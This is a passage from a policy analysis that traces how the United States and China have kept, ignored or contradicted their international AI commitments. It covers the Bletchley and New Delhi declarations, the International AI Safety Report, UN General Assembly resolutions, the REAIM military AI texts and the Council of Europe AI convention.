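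| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | United States only | "severe risks" | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | "credible external evaluations"; nothing on timing |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Both endorsed | No | No | No |

The New Delhi declaration kept little of the earlier safety wording. In a short section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", governments called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of public trust and of AI's benefits. They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the text, nor does any reference to Bletchley or Seoul.

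The New Delhi text may have taken one phrase from the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The resemblance could be a coincidence, since "deepening our understanding" is a common phrase in diplomacy. If the drafters did start from the Bletchley sentence, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important". "Security" usually means protecting a system from attackers, so a negotiator would have to read the New Delhi wording very broadly for it to cover a system that acts against its operators' wishes.

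None of the four texts requires testing before release. The voluntary pre-release checks that Trump ordered in June 2026 go further on this point than anything the United States endorsed at a summit.

### The American delegation in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation and told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He added that the administration had said so many times. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this rejection as a main theme of the speech.

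Kratsios argued that rules for AI should answer the needs of particular people and must therefore be local. In his view, a focus on safety and "speculative risks" holds back competition, protects large companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that officials who centralise power in the name of safety make it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and similar forums keep up "a general atmosphere of fear". He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact", but doubted that the change was much more than cosmetic.

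Very little of this directly conflicts with the Bletchley Declaration. Its endorsers set up no global regulator, left policy to each country and recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance, which Kratsios could also have endorsed. His attack on speculative risks is harder to reconcile with the declaration, because the governments at Bletchley had called the study of such risks urgent before there was much evidence for them. But he did not specify which risks he considered speculative, and his examples of "risk-focused obsessions" were climate and equity.

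He also told other governments that they did not need to join "purely symbolic" international efforts. His own government then endorsed a declaration that contained no concrete commitments. The Brookings commentary *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement might show the administration is somewhat open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, even as it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. If so, the administration should not object to the form of the Bletchley Declaration, which is also voluntary.

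The endorsement is weaker evidence that Washington still accepts the content of the Bletchley Declaration. The New Delhi text deals mainly with spreading the use of AI, and the American delegation had come to promote a programme for exporting American chips and models to countries that want to use more AI. Washington could endorse the text without changing its own policy, and nobody asked it to accept a sentence about control.

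### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, as the report's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recalled when the first full edition appeared. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament presented both this "State of the Science" report and the declaration as results of the summit. The declaration does not mention the report, but the report serves one of the declaration's aims, a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

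Independent experts write the report, with a secretariat from the British government and Bengio's institute in Montreal. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback on drafts. The panel does not endorse any policy, so a seat on it commits a government to very little. The panel is also supposed to "share and promote the findings" in its members' own countries, under terms included in the UK government's July 2025 list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*.

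The United States and China both had places from the beginning, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The interim edition of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), names Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for China but only the Department of Commerce for the United States. The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists Saif M. Khan of that department as the American nominee. The experts finished writing it in December 2024, so it reflects the Biden administration's participation.

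The change of president did not end American participation at once. The British list of July 2025 names a new American nominee, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. It marks Australia and the Philippines as "awaiting nomination", which suggests that Britain was tracking vacancies and that Warren actually held her seat. In an update issued that November, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries on the panel.

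The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, lists 29 countries. They again include China, and the United States is the only country from the January 2025 list that is missing. Bengio confirmed that Washington had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation when journalists asked for one.

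The refusal is somewhat puzzling because the new edition is closer to the administration's own priorities than the first. It no longer covers bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright, and concentrates on frontier risks. It reports, for example, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. CAISI has instructions to study this kind of danger. But the report still has a section on loss of control, has "safety" in its title, and originated in the summits that Vance had mocked. The administration may have disliked any of these, or it may have been avoiding another multilateral project.

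The refusal had a limited practical effect. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, and many of its writers work at American universities. On the Chinese side, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University remained senior advisers, but the AI company Zhipu, which reviewed the 2025 edition, did not review the 2026 one.

Washington's absence matters more as evidence of whether it keeps its promises. In the Seoul ministerial statement, the United States and the other endorsers resolved "to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". China never made that promise, yet in February 2026 it had a nominee on the panel and the United States did not. Declining to back the next report in the series contradicts the Seoul pledge, but only mildly, because American officials had commented on the drafts and did not obstruct publication.

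The conflict with the Bletchley Declaration is less clear. Its signatories promised to support an international network of research, which they can do in more than one way. According to Brookings, CAISI still convenes an international network of safety institutes, and an American official could argue that this work supports shared research.

### Withdrawn, contradicted, unused or restated

The administration neither withdrew from the Bletchley Declaration nor reaffirmed it in the January 2025 orders, Vance's speech in Paris as the press quoted it, the AI Action Plan or Kratsios's remarks in New Delhi. These are among its main public statements on AI, but an official may have disowned or confirmed the declaration elsewhere, in a letter, a briefing or an answer to a reporter. The British government's page still lists the United States as an endorser, but the government last updated it on 13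 February 2025, two days after the Paris summit closed, so it does not show Washington's position in 2026.

Of the four possible outcomes, "left unused" fits the Bletchley Declaration best. American officials had good occasions to mention it. In New Delhi, Kratsios told many of the same governments how the summits had changed since they met "to talk about AI safety", but he did not name the declaration from the first one. Washington declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the declaration's concern with "issues of control". At the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, White House adviser Katie Strickland emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty, according to Brookings.

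The Bletchley Declaration promised to intensify cooperation, which the United States has not done through the summits or the report. A case for "contradicted by conduct" would rest on that promise. But the declaration lets governments cooperate "as appropriate", and the United States agreed to new talks on AI risk with China in September 2026. The New Delhi declaration does not count as a restatement, because the two governments accepted nothing in it about frontier risks.

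The United States has not used the Seoul leaders' declaration either, at least in the same texts. It acted against the ministerial statement's pledge on future reports and has not otherwise used that statement. Washington has made no statement that Beijing could cite to dismiss the Bletchley wording, or that American negotiators could cite to revive it. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

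## The two UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024

No more than about thirty governments endorsed any one of the texts from Bletchley and Seoul. In 2024 the United States and China each led the drafting of a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. The Assembly has returned to the subject several times since, so American diplomats have had to decide more than once what to do about wording their own country had promoted.

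### What the Assembly asked of governments

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, Biden's ambassador to the UN, introduced the American draft on 21 March 2024. She said her delegation had consulted more than 120 countries, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024). The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 78/265 the same day. It was the Assembly's first resolution on AI, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law.

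The UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) uses the same three adjectives as Biden's executive order of October 2023, and applies them only to AI systems "in the non-military domain". These systems should be human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, and should respect human rights and international law, preserve privacy and serve sustainable development. The Assembly set no test for any of these qualities.

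Most of the requests to governments come with the verb "encourages" and leave room for "national priorities and circumstances". The Assembly encouraged governments to promote, among other things:

- measures to identify, test for and reduce risks while developers are designing a system and "prior to the deployment and use" of it
- ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities, misuse and AI incidents
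- human oversight of automated decisions that affect people
- watermarks or labels that help people recognise AI-generated content

The Assembly used stronger language on human rights, calling on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law.

The item on testing may be the most useful to a negotiator today. This resolution, which the United States and China both sponsored, refers to measures before deployment, whereas the summit declarations do not specify when developers should test their models.

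The UN General Assembly adopted the Chinese-led resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, on 1 July 2024. In UN usage, capacity building means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use a technology themselves. The resolution encourages richer countries to share knowledge, train people, take part in joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". It also asks the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties that developing countries face.

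| | Resolution 78/265 (led by the United States) | Resolution 78/311 (led by China) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | AI capacity building in developing countries |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Risks | A list that includes discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents and malicious actors | "potential risks and challenges", mostly unspecified |
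| Testing before deployment | Encouraged | No request |
| Human oversight | Encouraged for automated decisions | Not mentioned |
| Role of the UN | "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on such systems | "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation" |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Chinese-drafted resolution, 78/311, reuses much of the text of the American one, 78/265. It reaffirms the American resolution by name and repeats most of its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy systems, but omits the reference to privacy. It also keeps the warning about "improper or malicious" uses of AI but drops the long list of consequences.

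The US resolution cited the need for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and the Chinese resolution reused the phrase, calling on the international community to provide such an environment. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, then argued that American sanctions did not align with this principle and urged Washington to lift them, according to China Daily. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the policy Fu criticized was already in force when American drafters wrote the phrase.

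Neither resolution mentions loss of control. The closest passage, on human oversight in 78/265, gives as examples the review of automated decisions and redress for people harmed by them. These examples concern systems that work as their operators intend, such as one that wrongly refuses somebody a loan. The word "accidents" in the list of risks could cover a system that escapes its operators' control, but only on a generous reading.

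Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that AI "poses existential, universal challenges", and gave as examples deepfakes in elections, biased algorithms and disruption of the labour force. She also named the Bletchley Declaration among the initiatives the draft built on, but the resolution omitted the declaration's wording on control.

### Sponsorship and adoption without a vote

China sponsored the American text, though it was not among the 55 states on the draft of 11 March 2024. A Secretariat official read out its name with those of other new sponsors before the Assembly acted ten days later, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting.

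Other sources indicate that the United States co-sponsored the Chinese text. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) reproduces the draft of 25 June, whose first sponsors included Cuba and Iran but not the United States. Washington evidently joined in the following days. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reported it as a co-sponsor, and Zhao's *UN adopts AI cooperation resolution proposed by China* (2024) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry publicly thanked it for co-sponsoring. The UN's record of the July meeting should list the United States among the added sponsors, as the March record lists China.

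The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. The president asks whether the Assembly agrees to adopt the draft and, if nobody objects, declares it adopted. No state is recorded as having voted for the text, though any state could have demanded a vote and none did. A government that dislikes part of a text can let it through and then explain its position or dissociate itself from particular paragraphs, but it must do so promptly. In March 2024 Mexico's delegate asked to explain her country's position on the American resolution, and the president refused because the Assembly had moved on to the next item.

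A sponsor can take its name off a draft resolution before the General Assembly acts, but only the Assembly can revoke a resolution it has adopted. It has seldom done so, though in 1991, after an American campaign, it revoked its 1975 finding that Zionism was a form of racism. The Trump administration can disown resolution 78/265 at any time, but the resolution's recommendation to all 193 member states would stand unless the Assembly revoked it by majority vote.

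### From the Global Digital Compact to the scientific panel

Both resolutions referred to the forthcoming Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology. UN members adopted it without a vote in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. A body advising UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended the panel, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

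The Biden administration accepted the plan for new UN institutions and had helped prepare for them, presenting its own resolution as part of the same effort. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly in March 2024 that Washington intended the resolution to complement the negotiations on the Compact and the work of the advisory body.

The Assembly settled the details after Trump took office. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 expert members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports that the European Union welcomed the consensus and records no American objection.

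That silence is informative because the American delegate could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution, as she did that morning on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. She cast the only vote against that text, with 114 countries in favor and 19 abstaining.

### Washington's objections in 2025 and 2026

Within a month, on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios told a Security Council debate on AI that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The UN formally launched the dialogue the next day. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, Washington argued that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries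 should keep control of their own AI policies.

The United States repeated Kratsios's words later that year in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament and security committee, and added that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States this time demanded a vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the American delegate's explanation. She expressed a "strong objection" to the establishment of the panel "as currently constituted", although her government had let the Assembly establish it six months earlier. She called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the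 UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The summary does not record her mentioning either 2024 resolution.

WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside China and Russia. This shows how isolated Washington was. But about 70 member states did not vote, and Ukraine supported the panel, objecting only to the Russian nominee over his alleged links to a state-owned bank.

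All four states that declined to vote for the appointments had sponsored resolution 78/265 two years earlier. Sponsoring general language on AI evidently did not commit a government, even politically, to supporting the institutions that followed.

The United States took part in the dialogue's first full session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where Katie Strickland spoke for the White House, according to Brookings. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), an account of how the session ended, does not mention the United States, although China's state news agency would have had good reason to report an American protest.

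A month earlier, a State Department official had stated the American position more mildly, opposing global standards for AI but seeing some value in coordination on harms that actually occur, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Washington seems to have decided to attend the discussion while rejecting any UN role in governing AI.

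The session's co-chair, Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, counted more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online, 2026, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*). Among governments, capacity building, the theme of China's resolution, has therefore proved more popular than safety, the theme of the American one.

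A week before the session, the scientific panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI systems can do. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) names Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, as one of the panel's two co-chairs.

### The case for and against a UN role

Washington sees AI as a field of international rivalry and does not want to settle the rules in bodies where its competitors have a vote. The US delegate told the Assembly in February 2026 that AI will "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Nextgov described the White House as unwilling to let transnational organisations write standards that Russia and China can shape.

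At the February meeting, China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue", which would steer a scientific body towards the subject of China's own resolution. Britain, which voted for the panel, asked it to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement, and said the panel's legitimacy depended on its independence.

The charge of "centralized control" is much weaker, because neither body can regulate anything. The panel summarises existing research once a year, and the dialogue is an annual discussion. In Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, told governments that they did not have to wait for a structure that all 193 states accept. Tammsaar said that they should not "stop the innovation", a view compatible with Kratsios's. Neither body's mandate gives it the power to turn recommendations into rules, though the administration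 may fear that this will happen later.

Supporters of a UN role argue that no country can deal with AI alone. Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica after the February vote, said that AI makes countries depend on one another and so needs rules "that no State can build by itself". Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and asked that they be fairly included in shaping the rules. The dialogue's organisers, quoted by IT-Online, said that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say.

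The United States may also be worse off. Axios (2025) warned that if AI causes disasters, Washington might be outside any global agreement on how to respond.

None of this resolves the American worry about rivals, because an inclusive forum has to include China and Russia. But Washington has since opened its own AI talks with Beijing, so its objection must be mainly to the forum, and perhaps to the number of other governments in it.

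### How much of the wording is still in use

The UN continued to use the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" after Biden's executive order was revoked. Axios reported that Guterres used it in September 2025 to describe the dialogue's aims. The limit to civilian AI has also remained. Guterres told the Geneva session that the dialogue covers civilian AI, but warned that the same models and chips had reached the battlefield.

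The Secretary-General opened that session by asking whether people would govern AI together "or let it govern us". In March 2024 Thomas-Greenfield had urged the Assembly "to govern that technology rather than let it govern us". The similarity may be accidental, but his words resembled an American diplomat's at a meeting that the American government considered an overreach.

Resolution 78/311 reaffirms 78/265, and the United States sponsored that reaffirmation, but under Biden. It is unconfirmed whether the August 2025 resolution on the panel and the dialogue cites either of them. If it does, the Trump administration let the citation pass without a recorded objection. That would show only that the administration did not mind the citation enough to object, which is much weaker than restating the commitments.

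Since January 2025, American officials have directed their objections on AI at the new bodies and at global governance in general, but two parts of resolution 78/265 also conflict with current policy. One is its support for the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development goals, which both resolutions reaffirm. In 2025 the United States dissociated itself from an entire resolution about an international day, partly because it reaffirmed the Agenda, according to a United Nations meeting summary. An American delegate who followed that example would have to object to 78/265 too, even if they had no objection to its passages on AI risk.

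The other conflict concerns the UN's role. In 2024 Washington proposed wording that the UN system, "consistent with its mandate", makes a unique contribution to global consensus on AI. In 2026 it told the Assembly that two bodies set up partly for that purpose exceeded the UN's mandate. A government lawyer could reconcile the positions by arguing that helping states to agree falls short of governing AI, and that "consistent with its mandate" always limited the UN's role. Still, the United States has come closer to contradicting this part of the resolution by its conduct than any other part.

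The rest of 78/265 is merely unused, and some of it fits American policy in 2026 well. The administration now examines frontier models before release under a voluntary system, and it has agreed with Beijing to set up a channel for AI incidents. American negotiators could remind China that it sponsored language on both pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. The incident language is the weaker precedent, because the Assembly had in mind reports from users and outsiders and did not ask governments to notify each other.

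Resolution 78/311 originated with China, but it partly overlaps with American policy. Both the resolution and the administration seek to increase AI use in developing countries, though the resolution calls for assistance and shared technology while the administration offers American exports. A proposed UN fund for AI could test the extent of that overlap. General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock said in July 2026 that the proposal would move to the session opening in September and that it was too early to discuss figures.

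## The 2023 call for responsible military AI

The two UN resolutions of 2024 exclude military AI. The United States and China have both endorsed one general text on military AI, the call to action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands held that summit with South Korea in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The United States endorsed the text from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the text from the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026.

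### What both governments accepted in The Hague

REAIM (2023) invites companies, universities and campaigners, as well as governments, to join its call. Most of its 25 points recognise a problem or encourage an exchange of views. The most useful one for a negotiator is a promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. The call also stresses human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". That qualification matters because an officer who has only a few seconds to approve a target proposed by an AI system can hardly supervise the system.

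The call's promise of responsibility does not oblige governments to ensure that AI systems can be stopped, because a commander can answer for what a weapon did even if nobody could have stopped it. The call does not mention loss of control. Its participants conceded that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend and anticipate" the effects of bringing AI into military work, much as governments at Bletchley conceded nine months later that nobody fully understood frontier models.

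The call did not require any army to give anything up. Participants warned that adopting AI too slowly may put a country at a military disadvantage, and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. According to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, human rights experts and academics pointed out that the statement was not legally binding and failed to address concerns such as AI-guided drones.

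Reuters counted more than 60 endorsing countries at the time. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. In June 2023 the foreign and defence ministers of the Netherlands, which hosted the summit, told their parliament that more than 50 countries had joined, and singled out the United States and China as the most important players in the field. Their letter is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), a series of parliamentary papers on security policy.

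Governments committed to little by endorsing the call. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) says the listed countries underlined the need to put responsible use "higher on the political agenda" and to promote initiatives that help do this. The Dutch ministers hoped for much more. They told parliament that a broad dialogue was essential for reaching effective international regulation, an aim the Trump administration now opposes. China seems to have had a reservation about the venue from the start, since Reuters reported that it recommended working through the UN.

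### China's refusal in Seoul

The next REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, four months after the separate AI Seoul Summit. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports that 61 states supported the resulting Blueprint for Action but does not name them. A Korean news report that cites the ministry, *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), includes the United States among the 61. It also reports that China sent a delegation and attended the ministers' dialogue but chose not to support the text. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) counted 30 countries at the summit that did not sign.

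The Blueprint has 20 actions on AI's effect on international peace, the practice of responsible use and future governance. It is firmer on responsibility than the call. In The Hague, governments had promised to "work to ensure" that humans stay responsible, but REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the text of the Blueprint, says that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred". DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported that the Blueprint also added the need to stop terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. Another addition was wording on keeping humans involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons.

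China objected mainly to the nuclear wording, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. This is an outside account, and Beijing may have described its reasons differently. If the account is right, Beijing probably still accepted the principle, since two months later Xi affirmed with Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi may have been willing to accept this in conversation with one rival but not in a text for dozens of governments. Or Beijing may have disliked a process led largely by American allies and found the nuclear clause a convenient reason to stay out.

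### The American refusal in A Coruña

The third summit was planned for the second half of 2025 but met on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 endorsed its Pathways to Action on the closing day (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The number had reached 40 by 26 February, according to a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore (*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, 2026). The host's list has since grown to 45 states and includes neither the United States nor China (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026).

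| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states, from the host government | More than 50 | 61 | 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Declined |
| China | Endorsed | Declined | Declined |
| Human responsibility | Governments "will work to ensure" it | It "can never be transferred" | States and individuals bear it, "rather than machines and algorithms" |
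| Decisions on nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Human involvement | Not mentioned |

Waldersee's report quotes neither Washington nor Beijing on its reasons. Several delegates told her that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear binding themselves while their adversaries move ahead. The report also suggests that China had endorsed neither earlier text, but the Dutch ministers' letter contradicts this.

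The American reasons are easier to infer from the preceding months. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on AI in the military domain, though it had supported the previous year's version. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, had sponsored both. According to the American explanation quoted by Just Security, Washington feared a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology and American "warfighters" under "centralized control". That was a strong objection to a resolution whose main practical step was three days of informal talks in Geneva.

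In January 2026 the Pentagon, renamed the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and sets no limit on AI use beyond "any lawful use". By then the United States was not expected to take an active part in the summit.

Much of the text the United States declined describes ordinary good practice for a military that buys software. In REAIM (2026), governments recommended legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, risk assessments before deployment, thorough testing, operator training, and records that let investigators trace what went wrong. They also suggested voluntary steps between states, such as exchanging information on national policies and considering "crisis-communication arrangements" to prevent unintended escalation.

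The Pathways to Action also go further on control than the 2023 call. Governments listed "loss of control" among the risks of military AI, along with miscalculation, bias and escalation. They warned that fast advances, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", might outpace the methods for checking whether a system is reliable. AGI usually means a system about as capable as people across most tasks, and ASI one that far exceeds them. Washington endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024 but not this wording, and Beijing endorsed neither.

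The Pathways to Action do not mention nuclear weapons, although an expert commission that the Dutch government set up after the summit in The Hague recommended a binding agreement on human control over their use. RSIS found it unsurprising that nuclear-armed states would not want such a condition. China still declined, even though the clause that reportedly kept it out in 2024 was gone. Either the nuclear wording was never its only reason or it had found a new one. Its preference for the UN is a plausible reason, though the more concrete recommendations may also have put it off.

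### The American declaration on military AI

During the summit in The Hague, the United States also presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Unlike the call, it is open only to states, and its content is more demanding. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined by mid-November 2023, with China "notably absent". About a week later, Vergun (2023) gave the number as 47 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. It had reached 54 when the State Department held a first meeting of the endorsers in March 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

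The declaration sets out ten measures. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the text, in which states undertake, among other things, to:

- carry out legal reviews of military AI
- have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses
- train personnel to understand a system's limits
- test systems throughout their working lives
- keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour

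The ability to deactivate a system is a matter of control as well as responsibility. The declaration also places military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces this wording with a commentary. China never joined the declaration, but these passages give American negotiators wording that their own government wrote.

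At the March 2024 meeting, the endorsers planned three working groups, with the United States among the chairs. Just Security reports that the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, which in effect left the declaration unused. Whether the State Department still lists the endorsing states is unconfirmed. The Congressional Research Service named a "Political Understanding" on responsible military AI among instruments reported to Congress. Its title is almost the same as the declaration's, and it may be the same text.

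### How far the change of administration explains the outcome

The change of president explains the American refusal well. Under Biden, the United States endorsed both REAIM texts, promoted its own declaration and supported the 2024 UN resolution. Within thirteen months of Trump's return, it had voted against the next UN resolution, let the declaration's working groups lapse and declined to endorse the A Coruña text. That text was more detailed than its predecessors, but the detail is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because the text overlaps heavily with the measures Washington was urging on other countries in 2023.

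The 2025 change in US policy does not explain China's refusal. China turned down the Blueprint in September 2024, when Biden was still president and American diplomats were supporting the process. If the Democrats had kept the White House, A Coruña would probably have repeated the result in Seoul, where the United States endorsed the text and China did not. The 2023 call would still have been the only REAIM text that both countries endorsed.

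The change in US policy may have affected China indirectly. With the nuclear clause gone, a US administration that wanted China back in the process could have tried to bring it back, and China had less to lose by staying away when the United States did the same. The policy change probably also led some other countries not to endorse the summit's outcome. RSIS points to strain between the United States and Europe over Greenland, Ukraine and technology regulation, and to momentum lost during the delay. However, these are guesses about motive, and China's refusal in 2024 can be explained without them.

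China declined to endorse a new text in 2024 but has not, as far as the record shows, withdrawn its endorsement of the 2023 call. Its reported objection was to a subject that the call does not mention, so the refusal is almost no evidence of whether Beijing still accepts the call's passage on human responsibility.

The refusals in A Coruña are somewhat more informative, because the drafters tied the Pathways closely to the call. Governments presented the Pathways as a way to put the principles of 2023 and 2024 into practice, and pledged to make their own industries aware of them. An endorsement would have restated the call by name. Both governments declined to endorse the text, though they may have objected only to the new recommendations.

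American conduct is hardest to reconcile with the call's promise of "continuing the global dialogue on responsible AI in the military domain". Voting against three days of informal talks on that subject comes close to breaking it. A State Department lawyer could answer that the promised dialogue was with companies and academics and did not have to take place at the UN. The commitment on human responsibility has held up better, since neither the Pentagon's strategy, as Just Security describes it, nor the explanation of the UN vote rejects it. The fairest description of that commitment is that both sides have left it unused.

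American and Chinese negotiators could therefore still remind each other that in 2023 both governments accepted human responsibility for military decisions. They may not get another chance to restate this at a REAIM summit. When the third summit closed, nobody had announced a host for a fourth, and RSIS doubted that one more outcome document would be the best use of another meeting.

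## Two commitments made without China: the Council of Europe treaty and the network of AI safety institutes

The texts from Bletchley, the UN and The Hague are declarations and recommendations that are not legally binding. In the autumn of 2024 the United States also made two commitments that went further. In September it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is a treaty, and in November it helped found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members have technical staff and run tests together. China has no part in either, so neither can serve as a precedent shared by the two countries. But they provide some evidence of whether a treaty or joint technical work protects a commitment better than a declaration does when the president changes.

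### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members' foreign ministers adopted the convention in May 2024. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, took part in the two years of drafting. States that join must keep AI systems from undermining democratic institutions and processes. They must also set transparency and oversight requirements, such as telling users which content is AI-generated.

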